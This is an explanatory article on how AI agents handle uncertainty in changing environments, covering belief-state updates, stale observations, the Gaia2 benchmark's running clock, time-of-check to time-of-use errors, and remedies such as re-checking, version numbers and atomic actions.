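# Environmental Uncertainty in AI Agents: Changing Environments, Feedback Loops and Other Agents

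## Agents, environments and what an agent can observe

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as searching, calling other software, sending messages or moving a robot arm. It uses the results to choose its next step. In most current agents, a large language model makes that choice. The agent's environment is everything outside it that its actions can affect or that affects its results, including databases, websites, people and other agents. Environmental uncertainty is what the agent does not know about the environment's current condition, how it will change, and how it will respond to the agent's actions.

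Control engineers worked on versions of this problem in the 1960s. It matters more now that agents make purchases and edit live databases, where mistakes can be hard to undo. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, call the unpredictable environment the main obstacle to reliable agents in operation. They argue that even an agent with a perfect score on well-made tests, dependable infrastructure and no attackers can fail, because tests before deployment cover only a small sample of the situations it will meet. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't estimate how often such failures happen.

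### The loop

A traveller asks a flight-booking agent for a seat from Oslo to London on Friday morning. The state is the full condition of the environment at one moment, including which seats are free, what they cost and whether the payment service works. The agent never sees the state, only an observation, which is whatever the airline's website displays and can be partial, late or wrong. The agent's policy is the rule, learned or written, that it uses to choose its next action, such as "search again" or "book seat 14C", based on what it has seen so far. The action may change the state, the agent receives a new observation, and the loop repeats until the agent books or gives up. A trajectory is the full record of one run, with every observation and action in order.

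Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, also use a flight-booking agent, and they split the state into two parts. One is the log of the conversation and tool calls, which the agent can read in full. The other, where nearly all of the difficulty lies, is the airline's database, which the agent can reach only through its tools.

A language-model agent also has a harness, the software around the model that supplies its observations, carries out its actions and keeps its memory. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, describe how code turns the history into a prompt, the model continues the text, and a parser extracts an action from the continuation. The harness cuts or summarises a long history, which can lose information, the parser can fail on a malformed reply, and a hosted model may answer the same prompt differently on two occasions.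 Two transcripts that hold the same evidence in a different order or format can also lead to different actions. The model and harness together therefore determine the agent's policy, and changing the harness can change the agent's behaviour even if the model stays the same.

### The formal model and the belief update

Researchers usually write the loop down as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The standard account comes from Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. Its parts, with the flight case cut down to a single seat, are:

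- a set of states (the seat is free, or it is sold);
- a set of actions (look at the website, book, give up);
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance that the environment ends up in state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s;
- a set of observations (the website shows "available" or "sold out");
- observation probabilities O(o | s′, a), the chance of observation o once action a has led to state s′;
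- a reward R(s, a), a number for how good it is to take action a in state s.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on earlier states or actions. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, usually with later rewards counting for less.

An agent that reacted only to its latest observation would do badly here. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building, which would make the same move at all corners that look alike. The robot needs memory, and they propose compressing that memory into a belief state, which consists of the probabilities the agent assigns to the possible states given all it has seen and done. If the belief state is computed correctly, nothing else in the agent's history would improve its knowledge of the present state or its choice of action.

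The update after an action a and an observation o is Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a)

The sum is a prediction, made by updating the old belief b for any changes that the action and the passage of time may have caused. The factor O then corrects the prediction using the observation, and the divisor makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the agent starts by giving the seat a 0.8 chance of being free. The website shows "available" with probability 0.9 if the seat is free and 0.3 if it is sold, perhaps because the page refreshes slowly. Looking at the page does not change the seat, so the prediction stays at 0.8. The agent then sees "available". The probability that the seat is free and the page shows this is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the probability that the seat is sold and the page shows this is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the new belief is 0.72 ÷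 0.78, or about 0.92. If the page had shown "sold out", the belief would have dropped to 0.08 ÷ 0.22, or about 0.36. It would have stayed above zero because the page sometimes shows "sold out" when the seat is free.

A second "available" would raise the agent's belief from 0.92 to about 0.97, but only if the second page load is an independent reading. If the site serves both loads from the same saved copy, the second adds no information and the belief should stay at 0.92. A correct model would include the saved copy in the state. Treating the two readings as independent when they are not is an easy mistake, and it always makes the agent too confident.

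Suppose a successful booking earns 100 points and paying for a sold seat loses 200. If the agent believes the seat is available with probability 0.8, booking without looking has an expected value of 80 − 40 = 40 points. Looking first, and booking only on "available", raises this to 0.72 × 100 − 0.06 × 200 = 60. The agent should therefore look first if doing so deducts less than 20 points. Kaelbling and colleagues deliberately avoid treating information-gathering as a separate kind of action. Asking a question takes time and changes the situation a little, and a robot that drives into a wall learns where the wall is. Their model scores every action on the same scale, both for what it achieves and for what it reveals.

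The calculation assumes that 0.9 and 0.3 are correct. If the page actually shows "available" for 0.6 of sold seats, the belief after one look should be 0.86, not 0.92, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the error.

### Three sources of change

The transition probabilities lump together changes with quite different causes.

Exogenous changes are those that would have happened whatever the agent did, such as a stranger buying the last seat at 10:04 or a storm closing the airport. In the formal model, their probability is the same for every action available to the agent. Because these changes can occur between looking and paying, a belief of 0.92 applies to when the agent looked, not to when it pays.

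The agent causes other changes itself. Suppose it places a temporary hold on the seat while it asks the traveller for a passport number, then searches again. The flight now appears full because the agent is holding the last seat. If the agent mistook this for an exogenous change, it would abandon a seat it was already holding.

The remaining changes come from other agents that respond. For example, the airline's pricing program might count searches on a route and raise the fare when the count climbs. The transition probabilities then depend on another agent's policy, which may change as that agent learns, so a formal model with several agents must include beliefs about their policies as well as about the state. Classifying a change always depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The stranger at 10:04 is also an agent, but he doesn't belong in this category because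 he would have bought the seat anyway.

A single trajectory seldom shows an agent why its environment changed. If a fare rises from 140 to 180 euros after the agent's third search, the cause could be a scheduled price rise, a rule triggered by the agent's repeated queries, or a rival program bidding for the same seats. To tell these apart, the agent has to vary its behaviour, for instance by waiting before it searches again or by searching from a fresh session.

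*Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (Zhang, Yue and He, 2026), which draws on work with a system for reading heart ultrasound scans, lists three similar kinds of uncertainty, driven by nature, by the system and by agents. The two lists only partly match. System-driven uncertainty covers changes in the software infrastructure, such as an update to the deployment pipeline, and most of those changes are exogenous from the agent's side. Agent-driven uncertainty, which covers the mutual influence of cardiologist and AI, is much closer to the case of agents that respond.

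### Unclear instructions and doubtful answers

The booking can also go wrong even when the agent can observe the whole environment. "London on Friday" doesn't specify which Friday or which of several airports. The model may also be uncertain about a fact it should have learned, such as whether the airline requires the name exactly as it appears in the passport. A different step helps with each kind of uncertainty. The agent can ask the traveller about an ambiguous instruction and look up a doubtful fact. If it is uncertain about the seat, it has to check the environment or accept the risk.

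The line between uncertainty about the environment and uncertainty about the instruction is partly a convention. People are part of the environment, so a strict modeller could include the traveller's wishes in its state and treat asking a clarifying question as another way to observe it. The two kinds of uncertainty are still worth separating, because an agent that combines them into a single number cannot tell from that number what to do next.

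The agent also cannot determine its uncertainty about the environment by examining the model. Oh and colleagues tested a version of this approach on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a second language model played the customer. They compared the probabilities the customer model assigned to its own messages with those the agent's model assigned to the same messages, and the two sets differed markedly. A model's probabilities for what the agent will observe next are estimates of the environment's behavior, and they can be inaccurate.

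### Chance and ignorance

Uncertainty is usually divided into two kinds, aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, which no amount of further data removes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, which more data or a better model would reduce. The textbook example of aleatoric uncertainty is a fair coin before it is tossed. If the coin's bias is unknown, there is epistemic uncertainty as well.

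Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that this division fails for interactive agents. They point out that the definitions conflict even in toy cases. Suppose a learner has worked out that a coin lands either always heads or always tails. One school measures ignorance by how much the remaining hypotheses disagree, and these disagree completely, so ignorance is at its maximum. Another school measures it by how many hypotheses remain, and since only two do, hardly any ignorance is left. The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to estimate separately in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which measures of the two kinds, across a wide range of methods, had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, which means they were mostly measuring the same thing.

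The paper's main argument is that an uncertainty can change type during a conversation. If a traveller says only "London on Friday", no amount of training data can reveal which airport they mean, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. But the agent can ask, which makes it epistemic. If the traveller does not reply, it becomes aleatoric again until the agent thinks of another way to find out. The paper adopts the conclusion of two engineers, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, that the labels reflect which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce. Instead of dividing uncertainty this way, it calls for research on underspecified requests, when to ask follow-up questions, and richer ways to express doubt than a number. It still considers the two terms useful for describing training and choosing which data to collect, provided that writers state which definition they mean.

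The argument refutes the idea that chance and ignorance are fixed properties of a situation, but it is weaker against a relative version of the distinction. In the formal model, an action can reduce uncertainty about the seat if its observation probabilities differ between the states, as 0.9 and 0.3 do. If both were 0.6, looking would never move the belief from 0.8. An agent can therefore still ask, and needs to know, which uncertainty is reducible, by which actions and with how much effort.

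Uncertainty about an event can also change over time from chance to missing knowledge. Zhang and colleagues note that a future event can turn into a past fact that nobody recorded properly. At eleven o'clock, whether a stranger will buy the seat at noon is a matter of chance, but by five past twelve it is something the agent could know and may not.

The frameworks of 2026 mostly replace the two-way division with a longer list. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, keep the two old names and add three sources that come with acting in an environment, and they attach remedies to each. Applied to the flight, their scheme looks like this:

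| Source | In the flight case | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | "Friday" fits two dates | Ask for clarification |
| Epistemic | The model's knowledge of the baggage rules is out of date | Look it up, or hand over to someone else |
| Tool or environment | The page shows "available" for a sold seat | Verify, query again, check another source |
| Accumulated | The agent misread the date at step 2 and built on it | Replan, roll back, intervene early |
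| Between agents | Two agents trained alike agree on the same wrong fare | Weigh claims, arbitrate, keep dissenting views |

The first row supports Kirchhof's point, because it classes an ambiguous request as irreducible chance but recommends asking a question that would reduce it. Lin and colleagues concede something similar about the third row: a noisy reply from a tool is chance when it arrives, but the agent can often repeat the query. The list does, however, link each kind of uncertainty to something the agent can do about it.

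Oh and colleagues define the uncertainty of a whole trajectory as the sum of the uncertainty in the initial task and request and, for every turn, the uncertainty in the agent's action and in the observation that follows. A good measure should be higher for runs that fail. They tested three existing measures, each averaged over the agent's own actions, on τ²-bench with GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, and calculated how often a failed run ranked as more uncertain than a successful one. The results ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, where guessing would give 0.5.

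In this formulation, a fixed rule updates the state using only the agent's own actions and the messages it receives, so it cannot represent the stranger who buys the seat at 10:04. This is a serious limitation for changing environments. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that unreliable observations and randomly evolving environments may need a different treatment.

*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty about the present state from randomness in what happens next, which seems the most useful distinction here. An agent that only simulates possible futures can confuse the two. Suppose there is a 92 percent chance that an airline seat is free, and its status will not change. Alternatively, suppose the seat is certainly free, but there is an 8 percent chance that somebody buys it before the payment clears. A simulator would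 return about the same share of failed bookings in both cases. The agent should check with the airline in the first case, but in the second, checking gives somebody else more time to buy the seat.

### Giving language-model agents a belief state

Most language-model agents keep text rather than a belief state. *Belief Memory*, a 2026 paper on how agents store what they learn, finds that existing systems record conclusions from noisy observations as settled facts. In the flight case, the memory would hold "seat 14C is available" without the probability of 0.92. Several groups have therefore proposed storing probabilities explicitly, outside the part of the agent that chooses actions.

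The purest version is the Belief-State Engine of Chattopadhayay and Halder, in which a small program runs the Bayesian update and gives the language model only the resulting probabilities, not the raw history. They tested it with gpt-4o, a model from 2024, on the Tiger problem, a standard exercise in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Listening loses 1 point and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85 percent of the time. Opening the safe door gains 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Opening a door after a single reading loses 6.5 points on average, while opening one after two readings that agree gains about 6.7. With the engine, the agent listened 1.45 times per game on average and succeeded in 38 of 40 games. Without a belief, or with one kept in ordinary prose, the same model never listened and succeeded in 32 of 40.

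That result is neat but fragile. A second run of the same configuration succeeded in only 21 of 25 games, or 84 percent, compared with 80 percent for the rivals. On a larger task with 64 states, which involved breaking into a computer network, the returns did not differ clearly, and the prose belief had the highest average. The abstract names six rival methods and a replication on an open model, but Chattopadhayay and Halder say in the paper that they ran only two of the six, and not the replication, because of cost.

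In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) train a model to write the belief as short claims about the environment, each labelled on a scale from "confirmed" to "unknown". A second model chooses actions from those claims and the latest observation. Compared with training the same model to act directly, this raised the average success rate across three kinds of text adventure game from 58.3 to 72.8 percent for a model with 3 billion parameters, and from 74.0 to 79.3 percent for one with 4 billion. On the cooking games, however, the larger model did worse than with direct training, at 69.0 against 75.5 percent. The beliefs became more accurate as a game went on, with their Brier score, a squared error for probabilities, falling from 0.40 to 0.28.

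Kumar and colleagues tested whether an agent benefits from having a good belief by writing the beliefs by hand instead of having the agent learn them. In their household game, the agent can ask where an object is and receive a ranked list of places it might be. Access to these beliefs improved performance in partially observed games beyond what a simulator provides.

These experiments provide fair evidence that language models act better when a separate component tracks the probabilities, at least in small environments whose rules the experimenters largely knew. The Belief-State Engine needs the transition and observation probabilities in advance, but airlines, for example, don't publish them. The environments also change unusually little. Listening does not move the tiger, and in the network task, as implemented, no action changed the hidden state. In the household game, when the agent searches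 a cupboard without success, the probability that the object is there drops to zero and stays there, which is correct only if nobody else puts the object in that cupboard later.

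## Changes between observing and acting

A stale observation was true when the agent made it but is no longer true when the agent acts on it. For example, an airline's website correctly shows seat 14C as free at 10:01, a stranger buys the seat at 10:04, and the agent tries to book it at 10:05. A noisy observation may already be wrong when the agent makes it. The website might list the seat as available at 10:01 even though somebody bought it an hour earlier.

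Several independent readings taken at the same moment reduce noise because their errors tend to cancel out. They don't reduce staleness, since they all describe the seat at 10:01; that requires a later reading. In the formal model, the observation probabilities O represent noise, and the transition probabilities T represent the changes that make a reading stale. If an agent updates its belief when it looks and then thinks for three minutes, it has to apply T once more before acting to account for possible changes during that time.

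Some cases look like both staleness and noise. Suppose the website serves a saved copy of the page that was correct at 9:30. Whoever runs the site would call the copy stale, but the agent that loads it at 10:01 receives information that is already false, so for the agent it is noise.

### The chance of acting on a false picture

The simplest model assumes that changes arrive at random, independently of one another, at a constant average rate r. Divide the delay d between observing and acting into n short intervals. The chance that nothing changes during one interval is about 1 − rd/n, so the chance that nothing changes during the whole delay is (1 − rd/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−rd) as the intervals shrink. The chance that something has changed, and that the agent acts on a false picture, is therefore

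P(stale) = 1 − e^(−rd)

If a fact changes once every 20 minutes on average, its rate of change r is 0.05 per minute. An agent that acts three minutes after observing the fact then has a 14 percent chance of acting on outdated information, compared with 2.5 percent after 30 seconds. For short delays, the chance is close to rd, so halving the delay d roughly halves the risk.

The risk builds up over a long task. An agent that takes ten steps of three minutes each has a 78 percent chance of acting on outdated information at least once. This chance is the same whether the agent observes at the start of every step or only once at the beginning, because in both cases a single change during the 30 minutes is enough to make at least one action rely on outdated information. But observing at every step reduces the average number of such actions from 5.2 to 1.4 out of ten.

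The same arithmetic gives the length of time an agent can rely on an observation. In the booking example, one look at the page left the agent with a belief of 0.92 that the seat was free. If free seats sell at a rate of 0.05 a minute and nobody returns one, that belief should fall to 0.92 × e^(−0.15), or about 0.79, after three minutes of thought. With a gain of 100 points for a successful booking and a loss of 200 for paying for a sold seat, booking is worthwhile only while the belief is above two thirds. It falls below that after about six and a half minutes, after which the agent should look again or give up.

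Real changes are less orderly than the simple formula assumes. They often cluster, as when an airline updates all its fares at midnight, so a three-minute delay can be harmless at noon but leave the agent with outdated fares at midnight. A later change can also reverse an earlier one. If a seat switches between free and sold at the same rate in both directions, the chance that the agent's observation is wrong by the time it acts is (1 − e^(−2rd)) ÷ 2, which never exceeds one half. For a 30-minute delay, this gives 48 percent, compared with 78 percent from the simple formula. Finally, r should count only the changes that matter for the action. If a web page's advertisements change every few seconds but its fare changes twice a day, an agent buying a ticket should count only the fare changes.

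### Why longer thinking can hurt

Longer reasoning usually improves a model's choices, but it also lengthens d. Suppose that, if nothing changes, an agent chooses correctly 80 percent of the time after 30 seconds of thought and 90 percent after three minutes, and that any choice based on an outdated observation fails. When r is 0.01 a minute, the longer thought succeeds 87 percent of the time and the shorter one 80 percent. At 0.05 a minute, the two are almost equal, at 77.5 and 78.0 percent. At 0.2 a minute, the longer thought succeeds 49 percent of the time and the shorter one 72 percent. In this model, more thinking helps only while it increases the chance of a correct choice at a proportional rate greater than r.

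Current agents differ greatly in how long they take, even when they are about equally accurate. In *CompMat-Bench* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol passed 91 of 94 single tasks in computational materials science and Gemini 4 Argon passed 90, but their successful runs took a median of 1.5 and 18.1 minutes, respectively. A preliminary study in *AgentTime* (2026) had two coding agents re-implement existing programs. Claude Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average and passed 65.1 percent of the tests, while GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes and passed 60.5 percent. Each ran in its own maker's harness, so the difference cannot be attributed to the models alone.

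These times cover whole runs, but an agent normally observes its environment many times in a run, so they matter most for a fact that the agent reads at the start and uses at the end. If the fact changes at a rate of 0.05 times a minute, it has a 7 percent chance of being out of date after 1.5 minutes and a 60 percent chance after 18.1 minutes.

Thinking can also use up the time allowed for an action. An agent that works out the right reply to an offer two minutes after the offer expires has failed, even if everything it believes about the offer is correct. Most of the experimental evidence that slow agents do badly concerns such deadlines and comes from one benchmark.

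### Gaia2: a test in which the clock keeps running

Many tests of agents pause the environment while the model thinks, which hides both problems. *ARE* (2025), by researchers at Meta, notes that τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, and SWE-bench, a set of software repairs, both do this. Meta's platform, Agents Research Environments (ARE), runs simulations that do not pause. The researchers built the Gaia2 benchmark on it, and *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark most fully.

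Gaia2 simulates a smartphone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar, shopping and cabs, and 101 tools for using them. The phone comes in ten versions, each with a fictional owner and 400,000 to 800,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of messages, contacts and other content. Everything that happens is an event with a timestamp. Scenario writers arrange the events in a graph that shows which events depend on others. An event occurs only after everything it depends on has happened, either at a fixed time or at a set interval after another event. Some changes occur independently of the agent, such as a new flat appearing in the property listings, while others are responses to it, such as a friend's answer to its message.

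The simulated clock runs while the agent works. If the model takes 40 seconds to choose its next action, 40 seconds pass on the phone, and any event scheduled for that period takes place. The clock stops only between turns, after the agent has reported back and before the user responds. If the agent has nothing to do until a reply arrives, it can call a wait tool, which makes the simulation jump from one scheduled event to the next. A scenario lasting hours therefore takes minutes to run.

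The agent learns of changes through notifications or by checking for them. By default, it receives notifications of new messages, emails and calendar changes, but it has to check the shop for new products. The harness adds waiting notifications to the model's input just before each call to the model. If an email arrives while the model is reasoning, the model therefore sees it only after it has chosen its next action and the harness has carried that action out.

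One of the platform's example scenarios shows why notifications matter. The user asks the agent to get the family's streaming password from the user's mother and forward it to the user's father as soon as it arrives. The agent asks for the password in a chat and searches the chats for an answer, but the mother replies by email. Unless the agent notices the email notification, it will keep searching the chats instead of forwarding the password.

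To score a run, an automatic checker compares every action that changed something on the phone with a list of required actions written by human annotators. Actions that only read information don't count, so an agent can take any number of them. The agent must use the right tools and take the right number of actions, in the right order where one action depends on another and within a tolerance window where timing matters. Details such as an identifier must match exactly, while a language model judges whether the text of a message is acceptable. The checker agreed with human labels on 98 percent of 450 runs, compared with 72 percent for a language model judging alone. The conference slides for *Gaia2* note that checking actions also catches an agent that destroys something and then repairs it, which a check of the final state would miss.

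The benchmark has 1,120 scenarios in seven groups, or splits. Annotators wrote 800 of them, for the Execution, Search, Ambiguity, Adaptability and Time splits. The other 320 come from running a set of 160 scenarios under each of two complications. In the Noise split, tools fail at random and irrelevant events occur. In the Agent2Agent split, the main agent loses direct access to some apps and has to send requests to other agents that control them.

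### The scores of 2025

Froger and colleagues ran every model in the same simple harness, which makes one tool call per step, and repeated each scenario three times. They tested GPT-5 at several settings that control how much it reasons before acting. The table gives success rates in percent for three of those settings and for Claude 4 Sonnet without extended reasoning.

| Split | What the agent must do | GPT-5 (minimal) | GPT-5 (low) | GPT-5 (high) | Claude 4 Sonnet |
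|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Make many changes in the right order | 31.9 | 52.7 | 69.2 | 57.9 |
| Search | Combine facts from many look-ups | 26.2 | 64.2 | 79.6 | 59.8 |
| Ambiguity | Ask when a request is unclear or impossible | 20.6 | 39.6 | 51.9 | 24.2 |
| Adaptability | Revise its work when something changes | 19.2 | 30.2 | 40.4 | 38.1 |
| Time | Act within a time limit | 5.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 8.1 |
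| Noise | Cope with failing tools and distractions | 13.1 | 28.3 | 35.4 | 27.7 |
| Agent2Agent | Work through other agents | 11.5 | 24.6 | 17.9 | 27.9 |

GPT-5 (high) had the best average of all the models, at 42.1 percent, but completed none of the Time scenarios. GPT-4o, a much weaker model that scored 8.3 percent on Execution, completed 5.8 percent of them. In a typical Time scenario, the user tells the agent to ask some colleagues who is ordering the cab, and to order one itself if nobody has answered after three minutes. More reasoning improved GPT-5's results on Execution at every setting and worsened them on Time.

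Froger and colleagues then repeated the Time scenarios in an "instant" mode, in which the model's thinking takes no simulated time. GPT-5 (high)'s score rose from 0.0 to 34.4 percent, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1 to 26.7 percent. The models and tasks were the same in both modes, so this is strong evidence that elapsed time caused GPT-5's score of zero. The ranking of the two models also reversed, so a test that ignores thinking time could mislead someone choosing between agents.

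Slowness explains only some of the failures, however. Even when its thinking time was not counted, GPT-5 (high) failed about two thirds of the Time scenarios. Some of these scenarios require several actions at once within a narrow window, which a harness that makes one call at a time cannot always execute in time. Weaker models gained only a little from instant mode because the tasks were too hard for them.

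The experiment also does not show that reasoning itself is harmful. Claude 4 Sonnet scored about the same on Time with extended reasoning (8.5 percent) as without it (8.1 percent). Froger and colleagues found that the reasoning versions of Claude and Qwen wrote more at each step but took fewer steps. The delay before the agent acts is what matters, and it depends partly on the company running the model, since the same model is slower on busy servers.

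The results also provide little evidence about stale observations. In the Adaptability split, the environment changes while the agent works, and GPT-5's score rose steadily with more reasoning, from 19.2 to 40.4 percent. Notifications probably help here, because an agent that has acted on outdated information soon learns of the change and can often correct its work. The score of zero on Time is evidence about missed deadlines. The argument that slower agents more often act on outdated information rests mainly on the formula, which depends on a rate of change that Gaia2 does not measure.

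### Newer models and slow teams

The 2025 scores are now out of date, and as of June 2026, Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* had no submissions later than 30 September 2025. The most recent results are in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used 128 scenarios, 32 in each of four splits. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 21.9 percent of the Time scenarios, Gemini-3-Flash 25.0 percent and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 28.1 percent, each running as a single agent in a simple harness.

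All three are well above the best score of 2025, although they scored only 34 to 50 percent on Execution. The comparison is loose because the set is so small that one scenario is worth about three percentage points, and Feng and colleagues do not report whether thinking time counted against the clock. They also did not test the strongest models of late 2026, so it is not known how those would do on the Time split.

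Feng and colleagues mainly study teams in which one model, the orchestrator, divides a task among several workers. Most of these teams did worse on Time scenarios than a single agent running the same model. With Gemini-3-Flash, for example, the AOrchestra team design completed 18.8 percent of them, compared with 25.0 percent for the single agent. Feng and colleagues attribute this to delay, because the orchestrator can't change a worker's instructions until that worker has finished.

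To estimate that delay, suppose a worker runs for H steps and a change is equally likely at any point during the run. The orchestrator then waits H/2 steps on average before it can respond, and the chance that it responds within δ steps of the change is δ/H. With H at 30, the default limit in their experiments, the average wait is 15 steps and the chance of responding within three steps is 10 percent.

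Their remedy lets a worker pause and ask for new instructions whenever it runs into trouble. With Gemini-3-Flash, this raised the Time score to 37.5 percent, or 12 of 32 scenarios, compared with 8 for the single agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash the Time score stayed at 28.1 percent. Having the orchestrator check in at fixed intervals worked less well. More frequent checks helped on the Adaptability split but could interrupt the workers so often that overall success fell.

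In one scenario, the user wanted a cab booked only if a guest, Deniz, confirmed by email within three minutes. An AOrchestra worker waited 180 seconds, concluded that no confirmation had come and stopped. A second worker reached the same conclusion, and the checker marked the run as failed. In the new design, the worker also thought that time was up, but it noticed a new email and asked what to do. The orchestrator told it to read the email and pointed out when it had arrived. The worker found the confirmation and booked the cab, and the checker accepted the run. The deadline applied to when Deniz replied, but the worker had applied it to when it read the inbox.

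Benchmarks with a running clock can now also test commercial harnesses. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues at Apple, 2026) adapts Gaia2 to run with unmodified harnesses such as Claude Code. Its simulated clock keeps real time while the agent is busy and skips the idle gaps, and the harness gets the simulated time whenever it checks the computer's clock. In a test with 1,050 runs of 50 scenarios, a run on SCLATE and a run on the original Gaia2 disagreed about as often as two runs on the same system, so the new clock does not seem to distort the results.

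### Time-of-check to time-of-use errors

Security researchers have long called acting on a stale observation a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) error. A program checks a condition, then acts as if it still holds after it has changed. In the classic case, a program checks that it has permission to open a file, then opens the file by name, but the name may by then refer to a different file.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) applied the idea to language-model agents. An ordinary program may leave a gap of microseconds between check and use, but an agent has to read the result of its check, reason about it and write its next tool call, which took an average of 1.77 seconds in their experiments. They built a benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, from 66 existing tasks in banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack, each involving at least two tool calls, and labelled the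 tasks by hand. In 56 of them, the agent reads something and later acts on the assumption that it has not changed. The label means that an error is possible in those tasks, not that one occurred.

Three defences have been tested with GPT-4o. The first rewrites the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later, and it reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. The second monitors the agent's tool calls for risky pairs, which a language model identified beforehand from the tools' descriptions. It caught 25 percent of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference solutions but only 14 percent in the agent's own plans. The third merges a risky pair of tools into one, so the model does no reasoning between the two steps.

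With all three defences in place, the share of executed trajectories that contained a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 percent, and the average gap between the calls fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. On 66 tasks, the first drop amounts to about three trajectories, so it is weak evidence for the combined defence. The shorter gap is a much clearer result. But the system missed most of the vulnerable pairs, and merging tools can protect only the pairs that the system detects.

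A gap of 1.77 seconds hardly matters for accidental changes. If they occur at a rate of 0.05 a minute, the chance of one during the gap is about 0.15 percent. But the formula holds only if changes occur independently of what the agent is doing. An attacker who controls part of the environment can choose when to change it, which may raise the chance of a change during the gap to nearly 100 percent. The risk from an attacker therefore depends on whether there is a gap and how hard it is to time a change to fall within it.

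Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, studied the problem in agents that operate a web browser. They define the error by whether an action still refers to the same thing when the agent carries it out. For example, "Click the button at this position" is vulnerable if the position holds one button when the agent looks and another when it clicks. They tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they built and five real websites. The pages changed in three ways: elements moved or appeared, values such as prices changed, and items such as one-time passwords expired.

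All ten agents failed on at least one kind of change. Those that click on screen coordinates did badly when the layout shifted, because something else was then at those coordinates. Agents that refer to a button by its identity in the page's code often coped, since the reference finds either the right button or nothing. This did not help when a ticket rose from $500 to $700 while an agent with a $600 limit was thinking, because the reference still found the "buy" button even though the price was now over the limit. If passwords always expire before an agent can use them, it can retry forever without logging in.

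Jiang and colleagues propose recording changes to the page while the agent plans and checking the record just before the agent acts. If the record shows a relevant change, the system cancels the action and alerts the user. This shortens the gap between checking the page and acting on it from seconds to about a tenth of a second. The researchers acknowledge that a small gap remains, because a web browser offers no way to freeze a page while an outside program decides what to do.

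The difficulty with this defence is deciding which changes are relevant. The monitor ignores cosmetic ones such as a new background colour, but a late-loading advertisement would still trigger it. If such harmless changes occur every ten seconds on average and the agent takes five seconds to plan, the system will needlessly cancel 39 percent of its actions. A narrower check, such as reading the price again and comparing it with the limit, avoids most of these false alarms, but it requires the agent to state what its decision depends on.

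### Re-checking, version numbers and atomic actions

Databases have dealt with this problem for decades, because many users change the same records at once. The simplest remedy is to check again immediately before acting. In the booking example, the agent would think for three minutes, reload the page, and book within a second or two if the seat was still free. The second check only has to confirm the few facts the decision depends on, but it is of little use if the reloaded page comes from the same saved copy as the first.

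When a person has to approve the action, the agent should make its second check after the approval arrives. Suppose the agent finds the seat, asks the traveller to confirm and receives the answer 40 minutes later. At 0.05 changes a minute, the chance that something has changed is 86 percent. Human approval is a sensible safeguard for costly actions, but it can add more delay than the model's reasoning. If the price or the seat has changed, the agent should ask the traveller again.

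Version numbers protect against changes that happen after an agent re-checks a record but before it acts. The database gives each record a number and raises it whenever anyone changes the record. The agent reads that seat 14C is free at version 7 and later sends the request "book this seat if it is still at version 7". If someone else has bought the seat in the meantime, the record is at version 8 and the database rejects the request. However long the agent takes between reading and booking, it can't book the seat based on an outdated record.

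Retrying whenever the record has changed wastes work. Each attempt succeeds with probability e^(−rd), where r is the rate of change and d is the delay, so the agent needs an average of e^(rd) attempts. With a three-minute delay and 0.05 changes a minute, that is 1.16 attempts, which adds little work. With one change a minute, it is about 20 attempts, or an hour of work, and faster rivals may have taken every seat by then. When changes are this frequent, the agent can place a temporary hold on the seat before it starts working. A hold prevents changes rather than detecting them, but it keeps other customers waiting and may expire before a slow agent finishes.

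Another option is an atomic action, which combines the check and the change in one step that nothing can interrupt. Only the system that holds the record can make a step atomic, so the agent would send "book seat 14C if it is free and costs no more than 180 euros", and the airline's database would test the conditions and make the booking together. Lilienthal and Hong's merged tools resemble this, but they still make two separate calls 0.08 seconds apart, and another user could act in between.

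Atomic actions suit conditions that a database can test, such as a price limit. They are less useful when the decision requires judgment, as in "book the flight if my colleague's reply sounds like a yes". The agent has to judge the reply before it books, and the colleague may write again in the meantime. The agent could make the booking conditional on no newer message having arrived, but this requires the mail system and the airline's database to share a transaction, which they usually can't. An agent that books a flight with one company and a hotel with another may find the last room gone after it has paid for the flight. It then has to cancel the flight, perhaps for a fee, and cancelling doesn't fully undo the purchase.

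A database can undo an unfinished transaction, but once an email has reached somebody's inbox, the sender can only send a correction. Checking the facts just before sending helps, but they may still change before the recipient reads the message. "Seat 14C is free" can be true when the agent sends it and false when the traveller reads it the next morning.

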